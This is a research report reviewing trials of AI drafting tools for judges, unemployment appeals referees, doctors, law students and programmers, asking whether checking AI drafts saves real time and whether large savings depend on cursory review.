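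He first compared Merlin with his law clerks and interns at summarizing testimony. He asked the staff to track their time but did not publish the results. He wrote only that the staff took much longer than the common estimate of one hour for 25 pages, while Merlin answered within seconds. At one hour for 25 pages, summarizing 5,000 pages would take 200 hours, so Merlin could save considerable time in a case this large.

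The published example compared summaries of different evidence. Rodriguez asked an intern to describe curbside voting from one witness's testimony on one day, but Merlin drew on several witnesses. He found the intern's summary more focused and said it would have been more useful for copying into an opinion. He used Merlin's version to find the relevant evidence, and its links to the transcript helped his staff look up details. He did not report how long that took.

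Rodriguez then asked Merlin to draft findings and conclusions on one claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing violated free speech. He did this only after publishing his own decision on the issue. The first draft was 12 pages, of which he judged only two or three relevant. It discussed parts of the law that the claim did not concern and parties that the court had already dismissed. Its explanation of why the plaintiffs had a right to sue was too general to use.

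For the second attempt, Rodriguez asked only for findings of fact. He specified the parties to describe and the topics to cover, and asked for citations to testimony. He called the results "impressive". The new 10-page draft gave accurate examples of groups that had cut back their work with voters, such as one that canceled candidate forums.

The improvement came partly from work Rodriguez had already done. He acknowledged that he had to build some of his own judgments about the case into the instructions. In one instruction, he asked for findings "showing how" the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech. That wording favors evidence for one side, so a judge using the draft in a live case would still have to look for evidence for the other side.

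He could also compare the draft with his own finished decision. A judge without a finished decision would probably take longer to see which pages were irrelevant or what was missing. The test suggests that a judge can get a useful draft from a large record, but it provides no figure for the time spent writing instructions, checking the result or correcting it.

Rodriguez wrote in 2025 that he did not use generative AI to draft rulings he would issue, though he has since begun to do so in some cases.

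### More closed cases in Pakistan

A much larger trial took place in Pakistan, where researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT for trial courts. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 court opinions and laws. Judges can use it to do legal research, summarize documents, improve their writing or draft text.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges received a chatbot and training in how to use it for judicial work. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course.

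The researchers used court records to count the cases each district closed (its disposal rate), but did not time individual rulings. Districts where more judges had received the chatbot and the specific training closed more cases in 2024. In a district with the median share of such judges, about 20 percent, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can help courts get through more work. Appeals did not rise as a share of closed cases, so the judges do not seem to have gained speed by making decisions that more people challenged. Another AI model compared opinions that the same judges wrote before and after the training, and its choices suggested that quality had improved slightly. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with those choices about as often as with each other.

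But the gain looks large for how little the judges used the chatbot. If the trained 20 percent of judges produced the whole 6.3 percent increase, they would have closed nearly a third more cases each. Those judges each sent JudgeGPT about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks. Before the trial, the average participant decided about 115 cases a month, or 27 a week. At about one prompt for every five cases, such a gain would be possible only if each prompt saved a great deal of time or the training helped in other ways.

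Other explanations are possible. Trained judges may have passed on advice to colleagues, which would spread the gain over more people. The researchers randomized judges, not districts, and had only one year of court records from after the training began. Districts with more trained judges could have improved partly for unrelated reasons, although Mehmood and colleagues found that the districts were similar beforehand.

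It is unclear from the judges' own reports how much their working time changed. Before the trial, they spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. A later survey found no clear difference in research hours between judges with the chatbot and those without it, though those with it might have completed more cases in the same hours. The survey did not cover how long they took to check the chatbot's answers.

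Training may have reduced the need for checking. Judges who learned to use JudgeGPT for their work more often asked it to improve or summarize text, and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions. A judge who has just written a paragraph can quickly see whether an edited version keeps its meaning, but has to do research to verify an unfamiliar legal answer. Nevada's referees, by contrast, have to check findings that the tool wrote.

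### Faster checks of debt cases in Los Angeles

A trial published in July 2026 measured how fast people can check legal documents with AI, but the participants were law students. They reviewed requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued does not respond. In debt cases, the Los Angeles County Superior Court must confirm that the company suing has met a list of legal requirements, such as proving when the debtor last paid.

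For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that recommends a finding on whether each requirement is met and quotes the evidence from the case file. They randomly assigned 66 students to work with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. The files averaged about 55 pages.

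Students with the tool were 25.9 percent faster on the average requirement, and their accuracy was 6 percent higher. They saved the most time, about 30 to 34 percent, when they would otherwise have searched several pages for a particular fact. They saved less time when tracing who had owned a debt, which takes more reasoning, and that saving could have been due to chance. Students caught most of the wrong recommendations but accepted some.

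These results are more encouraging than Colorado's, and they include the time spent checking the AI's work. A likely reason is that the students had a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, and the tool showed them the evidence for each answer. A referee could probably check a ruling's dates and quotations in a similar way. But the students did not have to edit prose, judge witnesses or search hours of testimony for facts that nobody had listed in advance.

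The saving might also be smaller for the court's own attorneys, who already spend about four minutes on a case. The tool saved students 12.8 seconds per requirement, which implies that each requirement took them about 49 seconds without it and 37 with it. Over the seven requirements, that is 5.8 minutes per case without the tool and 4.3 with it, so the students using it were no faster than the attorneys are now.

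The attorneys' speed may make them less accurate, however. When the researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, they found 4 percent had defects serious enough that the court should have denied it. The court might therefore benefit more from using AI to make its four-minute reviews more accurate than from shortening them. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could show what happens when experienced staff use the tool every day.

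### What each study timed

The table lists the time or output that each study measured and the work that its result leaves out.

| Study | Participants | What the study timed or counted | Result with AI | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Magesh and colleagues | 8 adjudicators | Minutes spent drafting follow-up questions, logged by software | 4 seconds saved on average, which could be chance | Writing and checking a ruling, and the parties' time answering extra questions |
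| Britain, Home Office | 60 decision-makers with summaries and 15 without, then 45 and 15 | Minutes spent reviewing interview transcripts, reported by participants | 23 minutes saved, or 32% | Specialists' vetting of every summary, and writing the decision |
| Texas, Rodriguez | 1 judge and his staff | Time to summarize testimony, with no minutes published | Seconds for the AI, much longer for staff | Time to write instructions and to check and correct draft findings |
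| Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues | 1,559 judges | Cases closed per district in a year | 6.3% more at the median share of trained judges | Minutes per ruling and time spent checking the chatbot's answers |
| Los Angeles, Worledge and colleagues | 66 law students | Seconds spent checking each legal requirement in a debt case | 25.9% less time | Drafting or correcting a ruling, and the speed of experienced court staff |

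## Do other professionals who check AI drafts save time?

In randomized trials, doctors who check AI-written notes save between nothing and about 22 minutes a day. Law students work faster with AI, and programmers probably do too with the tools available since late 2025. But people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In one trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. None of these jobs closely matches a referee's, because none involves deciding a dispute on a fixed record.

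### Doctors and AI-written notes

An AI scribe is software that records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the medical file. The doctor then edits the draft and signs it. Like a referee who presided at the hearing, the doctor was there for the conversation and usually checks the draft while still remembering it. The doctor's task is easier than the referee's in some ways, since a note takes only a few minutes to write and the doctor doesn't have to choose between two opposing witnesses.

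*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. Researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another AI scribe called Nabla, or no scribe, and computer logs recorded how long they spent writing notes. Over two months, Nabla cut that time by 9.5 percent compared with no scribe. DAX cut it by 1.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

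The saving per note was small. According to 24x7 Magazine, the average time per note for Nabla users fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The comparison figure also fell, by 18 seconds, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over 20 visits.

This average probably understates how much Nabla helped when doctors used it, because they used it in only 29.5 percent of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds in each. That is close to the result in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, where using a scribe was associated with 73 seconds less writing per patient, or 28 percent. But the emergency study was not randomized, and it counted only the writing doctors did during their shifts.

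A second randomized trial involved 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system over 24 weeks, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but start dates are assigned at random. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, with no loss of note quality.

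A much larger study without random assignment found a similar figure. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* compared 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight scheduled hours, a 10 percent reduction according to Mass General Brigham. Their total time in the records system fell by only 13 minutes. The three-minute difference may be due to chance, or adopters may have spent slightly longer on other tasks in the system.

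A large saving in writing time can also shrink once the rest of the job is counted. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians held simulated appointments with and without an AI scribe. Documentation took up 36 percent of the appointment without the scribe and 11 percent with it. But the clinicians spent extra time reviewing and editing the AI's note, and the whole appointment was not shorter by a statistically significant amount.

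Doctors in the UCLA trial said they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". The true rate could be higher, because doctors cannot report errors they miss. A scribe can also attribute a statement to the wrong person, which would be worse in a ruling than in most medical notes. For example, a draft in the hotel cook's case could record the employer's accusation that she never called as her own admission.

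These savings are far below Nevada's estimates, even though doctors check their notes under favorable conditions. If a scribe's 28 percent saving applied to a ruling that takes an hour, the referee would save 17 minutes, whereas Nevada's review time of 10 to 30 minutes implies a saving of 30 to 50 minutes. The comparison is rough because a ruling has both more standard text for AI to supply and more statements to check than a medical note does.

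### Law students and legal writing

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and the researchers timed them and graded their work without knowing who had used AI. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

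Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues tested two newer tools in 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview model plans its response before giving it, and Vincent draws on a library of legal sources. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that 127 students each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract or memo, and analyzing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. This time the tools significantly improved quality and efficiency, according to LawNext (2025).

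None of those tasks required the students to check a draft against hours of testimony. Analyzing a complaint comes closest, because the student has to work from a document, but a complaint contains one side's allegations and no evidence from the other. The students also chose how carefully to check the AI's work, and an error they missed could not lead to an appeal. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up legal writing, but it provides little evidence of how long a full check takes.

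In April 2026, Schwarcz and three other Minnesota professors published another trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, with about 100 second- and third-year students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. All three trials tested people still learning to do legal work, who may gain more from a draft than a referee who has written hundreds of similar rulings.

### Programmers who felt faster

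A programmer who uses AI has to read, test and correct the code it writes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how using AI affects working time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on real tasks from open-source projects, whose code is public. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

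The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, according to Fortune, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a range of 2 to 39 percent for that slowdown, so AI probably did not save them time.

The developers still had this impression after using AI. METR (2026) later noted in a survey report that they had overestimated the effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. On a task that takes an hour without AI, that is like spending 71 minutes and believing it took about 47.

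These developers resemble experienced referees more than the law students do, because they knew the work well and had to approve the result themselves. But the tools were much weaker than today's, and METR's later results look better. In August 2025, METR began a new trial with 57 developers, including 10 from the original study.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
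| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Those who returned for the later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers in the later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later ranges include no effect, but METR believes the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Others held back certain tasks, and one avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

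Timing tasks had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while the AI was busy and could not easily say how long each task had taken. The same problem would arise with a referee who opens another case while the AI generates a draft.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become. Part of the difference may come from tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

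Savings estimated from logs of AI-assisted work can also be very large. METR (2026) analyzed how seven of its technical staff used an AI coding tool and estimated that the assisted tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people choose to use AI for the tasks it suits best. An agency that reported savings only on appeals its referees chose to draft with AI would have the same problem.

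### More code, and more code to review

The best evidence that AI can greatly increase output comes from a software company that ordered its engineers to double theirs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there for 28 months. The company measured output in pull requests, or proposed code changes, and the monthly average per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

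Not all of that increase was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone, they estimated a gain of about 46 percent by April 2026. The developers worked slightly more days, but this explained at most a fifth of the gain. Their code changes also became longer, so they had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

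The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise. This is encouraging, but a revert, like a successful appeal, requires someone to notice the error first. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects that cause trouble later. Humans were also reviewing a smaller share of the changes by the end of the study.

The study counted output, as an appeals office's disposal rate does, and did not time individual tasks. Some of the work went to reviewers. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Changes labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable changes by the same person.

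In this company, one person could save time on writing code while a colleague did more of the checking, but a Nevada referee does both jobs. A referee's total hours would therefore reflect both the time saved on writing and the time added by review, while figures for only the developers who wrote the code would leave out the added review time.

AI review tools do not necessarily reduce the workload either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that software maintainers reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests after adopting an AI reviewer, with about 14 percent more comments on each. Contributors had also started submitting more changes, so the extra work may partly reflect their higher output.

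Much of the extra code never becomes a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With the full set of tools, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent.

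Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. Appeals have the same limit, because faster writing cannot shorten the hearing. The increase in releases also did not clearly benefit users. The number of new apps rose to varying degrees on four large app marketplaces, but total use of newly launched apps did not grow.

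### British civil servants and Copilot

The British government gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, according to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. Microsoft says the trial found that Copilot saved users an average of 26 minutes a day. Werner (2025) explains in *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* that this figure comes from the civil servants' own reports. It has the same weakness as the times that Home Office decision-makers logged for asylum cases.

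In one of the participating departments, the Department for Business and Trade, 300 employees kept a diary for a week (*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot*, 2025). They recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators then adjusted the savings, counting the time as a loss if the employee had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

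This adjustment reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours and on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4 hours. The saving on drafting written documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3 hours.

The evaluators also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Another analyst scored the results for accuracy without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Average saving in the diaries, after adjustment | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with and without (out of 5) |
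|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| Data analysis | 36 minutes | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 and 5.0 |
| Summarizing research or reports | 48 minutes | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 and 2.5 |

People using Copilot thought they saved 12 minutes per email, but the observed difference was 13 seconds. Data analysis took longer with Copilot and was less accurate, although participants recorded a time saving in their diaries.

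So few people took part that differences in skill could explain any of these results, and the observed tasks were not the ones in the diaries. The test therefore gives more reason to doubt the diary figures than to use its own figures instead. The large saving on summaries is plausible, because Copilot can do much of the reading as well as the writing. But a referee has to know what is in the record, so a summary can't replace as much of that reading.

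The department did not find that the reported savings led to higher productivity, though it collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it. Staff in legal and policy roles reported only minor benefits. One explained that with legal text "it's important that every word is right", which is also true of a ruling.

### Why felt and measured time differ

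Some people may mistake less effort for less time. Compared with doctors who had no scribe, doctors who used DAX in the UCLA trial did not clearly save time on notes, but their average score for how demanding their work felt improved by 40 points more on a 400-point scale. One programmer in METR's later trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. All eight adjudicators in Colorado called their tool useful, although it saved them almost no time on average.

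Less effort is a benefit, since a referee who finishes the day less tired might make better decisions or stay in the job longer. But an agency that expects to close more cases also needs its referees to save time.

The speed of the first draft probably adds to the impression. A page of text appears in seconds, and most of the work seems done. The rest is a series of small tasks, such as opening an exhibit, comparing a date or rewording a finding. A referee may remember the two minutes the draft took and forget the 25 minutes spent on these tasks, especially if other cases came up in between.

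People may also leave checking out of their estimates because they do not think of it as part of the AI task. Platformer describes a study by Workday, a business software company, in which long reviews of AI-written material offset much of the time employees said they had saved. Sometimes a manager produces the draft and a subordinate has to correct it. The manager's estimate of their own time savings could then be accurate even if the organization lost time overall.

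Finally, people who say AI saved them time are guessing how long the task, such as writing an email, would have taken without it. That guess gets harder as they forget what working without AI was like. Nevada's figures for unaided rulings have the same weakness.

Measured time can also be misleading. The logs in the UCLA trial recorded time spent writing notes, so they would not include the time a doctor spent sorting out an error with a patient a month later.

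### Where real savings are most likely

Copilot could save little time on an email that takes under eight minutes, and much more on a report that takes 42 minutes to summarize. It should likewise be possible to save more time on rulings that take longer to write, as long as checking time does not grow as fast as writing time. Nevada's 10-minute rulings seem closer to the emails.

Knowing the material well can make a draft quicker to check, as when a doctor reviews a note just after hearing the patient. But people who already know exactly what to write need less help writing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 percent in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimate was 12 percent, which could be due to chance. The programmers METR found to be slower with AI were also experts in their own field. A referee with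 a trusted template for attendance cases is in a similar position, and may gain more from AI in an unfamiliar area of law.

Errors also need to be quick to find. Programmers can run the code an AI has written, and automated tests catch many mistakes without anyone reading every line. The referee in the cook's case would have no similar way to discover that the draft had left out the admission by the cook's supervisor. This difference is a strong reason not to expect an appeals office to match the software company's gains, even with the same AI model.

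Practice also seems to matter. Developers at that company produced about 12 percent more when they first adopted AI, and about twice as much after nine months, though part of the later increase may reflect better models or changes in how the company worked. Most trials with adjudicators and doctors have lasted only a few months, so they may have been too short to show gains from experience, or to show people checking less carefully as they get used to a tool.

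Checking a draft is therefore most likely to save real time when the ruling is long, the area of law is unfamiliar to the adjudicator, and the check happens within a day or two of the hearing. Nevada's referees have up to 30 days to issue a decision, so an office that wanted this saving would have to get drafts to them while they still remembered the testimony.

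## Do large savings depend on reviewing less?

When a ruling takes all day to write, an adjudicator can review an AI draft carefully and still save a lot of time. On shorter rulings, large savings often require a cursory review, unless the adjudicator remembers the hearing well. Adjudicators could also come to review less carefully under deadlines and after seeing many correct drafts. Experiments on other tasks make that plausible, but none of them involved adjudicators.

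### The critics' argument

Morgan Shah, director of community engagement at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo in 2024 that the state would get the savings it wanted only "if the review is very cursory". Shah added that a thorough reviewer would not save much time. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A proper check of a draft takes nearly as long as writing the ruling.
2. The agency reports large time savings.
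3. Therefore, the agency's check must be cursory.

The conclusion follows only if the reported savings are real. If the agency has overstated them, its referees could be checking every draft properly and saving little. Overstated savings may be part of the explanation in Nevada, where the agency's estimate of review time rose from 3–5 minutes in 2025 to 10–30 minutes in 2026.

Michele Evermore, a former deputy director for unemployment modernization policy at the U.S. Department of Labor, raised a different concern, about referees who receive a recommendation and "just have to check a box" while under pressure to clear a backlog. Even if a referee could check a draft fully in 20 minutes, that pressure might cut the check to five.

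### Does a proper check take nearly as long as writing?

Large savings do not depend on reviewing less when rulings are long. Finding the law and writing a decision take significant time, and Stanfield told Route Fifty that appeals need specialists who know both state and federal law. If a ruling takes eight hours to write after a five-hour hearing, rereading the whole transcript and reviewing the draft takes 199 to 219 minutes, less than half as long. Even Bryan Driscoll, who attacks the tool in The Nevada Independent, calls the gain on complex appeals meaningful.

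A full check still limits how large the saving can be. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the limit as a ratio:

> Greatest possible speedup = unaided time ÷ (time spent instructing the tool, waiting for it and checking its draft)

If checking takes 199 minutes and nothing else takes any time, the referee can finish the eight-hour ruling at most 2.4 times as fast. Under Stanfield's 2025 figures, the ruling would take at most seven minutes, or nearly 70 times as fast. The referee can't reread five hours of testimony in seven minutes, so saving that much time requires relying on memory.

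Stanfield replied that referees remember the hearing because they were there. This is a good reply when the hearing was short and recent. Suppose the hearing takes an hour and writing the ruling unaided takes another hour. Rereading the full transcript and reviewing the draft takes 48 to 68 minutes, so the critics are right about that case. A referee who remembers enough to reread only a quarter of the transcript needs about 20 to 40 minutes and saves the rest of the hour. But the referee cannot be sure that the memory is accurate without checking the record.

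Many appeals are simple, as supporters could also point out, which makes it easier to believe that the checks are thorough but harder to believe that the savings are large. If the person who appealed does not attend the hearing, for example, the record may be so short that a referee can check the whole draft in ten minutes, but the referee could probably have written that ruling in ten minutes too.

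### Were unaided rulings any better?

Supporters can also accept that some reviews are cursory but argue that the old method was no more careful. Ho and colleagues provide some evidence for this at the stage before an appeal, from federal audits of states' initial decisions on unemployment claims. Auditors score each decision out of 100, and a decision needs at least 95 to pass. The federal government considers a state's performance acceptable if 75 percent of its decisions pass. From 2010 to 2019, states met that standard only 52 percent of the time. New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania were among those that met it less than 5 percent of the time.

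Those decisions predate generative AI, so they show that unaided work is often poor. But appeals exist partly to correct bad initial decisions, so carelessness in those decisions is a reason to take more care on appeal. The audits also can't show whether referees check AI drafts properly. They only suggest that a cursory check might do less harm than critics assume, because rulings written without AI have flaws too.

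A draft may also include something that a tired writer would miss. In the hotel cook's case, a referee might forget that warnings expire after 90 days, and a draft that included the rule would improve the ruling. Two of Colorado's adjudicators said their tool helped them in this way.

However, a draft also introduces errors, and reviewers often miss them. In the planted-error experiment that Fox and colleagues describe, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. A draft improves rulings overall only if what it adds outweighs what it gets wrong, and no known trial has measured that for rulings.

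These replies about quality limit the critics' argument but do not refute it, since a cursory check is still cursory even if the old rulings were bad. The replies about time refute it for long rulings, and for medium-length ones that the referee remembers well.

### Deadlines and caseload targets

Federal rules set deadlines for unemployment appeals because delay can leave people without income. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard for Appeals Promptness* (1972), a state complies if it decides at least 60 percent of first-level appeals within 30 days and 80 percent within 45. The rule was a response to a 1971 Supreme Court case about delays in paying benefits.

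The federal count starts on the date of the appeal, not the hearing. If the hearing takes place on day 25, the referee has five days to issue a ruling that counts toward the 60 percent. Nevada gives referees 30 days after the hearing, so a ruling can meet the state's limit and miss the federal one.

The federal rule leaves room for complex issues to take longer, and a state can comply even if a fifth of its rulings take more than 45 days. But many states have been far behind. Nationally, only 23.3 percent of first-level appeal decisions came within 30 days in fiscal year 2023, according to *Building Resilience* (2025).

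The penalties for missing federal targets are weak. Ho and colleagues report that a state with unacceptable results must submit a corrective action plan, and that states submitted 874 of these in 2022 for all kinds of deficiencies. The only harsher penalty is to withhold all administrative funding, which the federal government appears never to have done. Referees therefore probably feel more pressure from their own managers and the queue of waiting claimants than from the federal government.

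A manager can reduce checking just by raising a quota. No quota for Nevada's referees is publicly known, but suppose an office raises its target from 14 appeals a week to 19 because it assumes each AI draft takes 20 minutes to check. A referee who also rereads the transcript of each one-hour hearing needs 58 minutes per draft and still closes only 14. To reach 19, that referee has to work about 12 extra hours a week or stop rereading transcripts.

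Driscoll argues that a Nevada referee who keeps rejecting drafts would become "the bottleneck" and would know it. Driscoll is an outsider, and no referee has publicly confirmed this. But heavy caseloads have coincided with worse decisions before. Ho and colleagues found that the share of initial decisions passing the federal audit fell from more than 80 percent before the pandemic to less than 60 percent early in it. Workload is one possible cause, but states were also running new benefit programs and training new staff.

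Nevada's backlog has since shrunk, so its referees may be under less pressure than when Evermore spoke. They won't necessarily have more time per case, though, because an office with fewer appeals may end up with fewer referees. Federal funding for running state programs depends partly on the number of claims, and it fell by about 32 percent in real terms between 2010 and 2019. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* points out that hasty review could also bring back the backlog if more people appeal wrong rulings.

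### Why people miss rare errors

As a drafting tool improves, referees have fewer errors to find, but people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that measured this. Participants decided whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same person. The table shows the share of mismatched pairs they missed and what that implies for every 100 pairs.

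| Mismatches per 100 pairs | Share missed | Mismatches missed per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 10 | Nearly 50% | About 5 |

Fewer mismatches in total got through when they were rare, so the effect is no reason to prefer a less accurate tool. But the number missed fell by only 60 percent, while the number of mismatches fell by 80 percent. An office that expected its staff to keep catching three out of four errors would predict 2.5 missed errors, but its staff would miss 5.

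The cause seems to be caution about reporting an error. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people could distinguish them about as well as when they were common, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. Similarly, a referee might stop at the word "reminded" in the first week but let it pass after 50 accurate drafts.

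Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1 percent of them. The majority verdict of seven students was even worse, because most of the group usually missed the same kind of target.

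Nevada plans to involve two workers in each case, without requiring a majority vote. If either can stop a faulty ruling, a second reader should help unless both overlook the same things. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which pairing people up did not improve their detection of rare targets. Forcing them to respond more slowly did not help either, which suggests that extra time alone may not restore careful checking.

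The effect could be weaker for referees than for these participants. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right, and referees seldom get such quick feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two face-matching studies that found no significant difference in performance.

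Checking a ruling also differs from scanning an image because a referee can follow a rule, such as opening every exhibit the draft cites, no matter how rare errors have become. That should protect against wrong dates and misquotations, but it would do less to catch omissions.

Experience may do little to help adjudicators catch errors. *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals were no better than other people at matching faces to identity documents, including when fakes were rare.

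### What happens when the tool is usually right

Research on monitoring reliable automation adds a second problem. People may adopt the tool's wrong answer even after reaching the right one themselves.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested this with 129 people. Participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they matched. They then saw the result from a simulated recognition tool and could change their answer. They knew the tool was right 92.3 percent of the time, which is close to the 90 percent that Nevada's contract requires.

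The tool improved their accuracy overall, and it helped most when time was short. But when it was wrong, they did worse at every speed than they had without it. An earlier version with an easier test showed the same pattern, though the effects were too small to rule out chance. Hua and colleagues also describe a study in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less when they were under more time pressure.

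This experiment supports Evermore's concern, but it also shows why an agency might want the tool. Rushed people with a good tool did better on average than those without one. The harm occurred in the minority of cases where the tool was wrong.

More scrutiny does not always mean fewer errors, because people can also spoil correct answers. The recognition system that Mueller and colleagues used got every pair right. Participants knew it had been more than 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests, yet none matched its perfect score. Referees have better reason to overrule their tool than these participants did, because referees saw and questioned the witnesses.

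Few studies have followed reviewers long enough to see whether they become less careful. As the work went on in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI-written text came to accept speculative content as "good enough". Their heavy workload probably made this worse, but an appeals office can be busy too. The same tolerance may partly explain why British asylum caseworkers have reported so few faulty AI summaries.

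State senator Skip Daly predicted the same thing for Nevada in The Nevada Independent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Trials with adjudicators have so far been too short to test this prediction well. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) treats such change as an effect researchers must plan to measure.

People may also check less because, as Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, evaluators stop inspecting work closely once the effort outweighs the expected benefit. For example, at least 50 of 300 examined papers submitted to a machine learning conference had fabricated citations, even though three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Cao says lawyers still check AI-written briefs because courts punish those who don't.

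A referee's incentives may be closer to the conference reviewers' than to the lawyers', because late rulings appear in the monthly statistics while a wrong finding may never be noticed.

### Three outcomes with the same case count

Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI-drafted brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, which is the larger saving by the clock.

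An appeals office has the same difficulty. Suppose AI drafts cut the time for each ruling from 60 minutes to 20, and the office closes 19 appeals per referee each week instead of 14. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen.

| | Findings checked against the record | Wrong rulings per 100 | Appeals closed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90% | 4 | 14 |
| Same scrutiny in less time | 90% | 4 | 19 |
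| Less scrutiny, no loss of accuracy | 30% | 4 | 19 |
| Less scrutiny, more errors | 30% | 8 | 19 |

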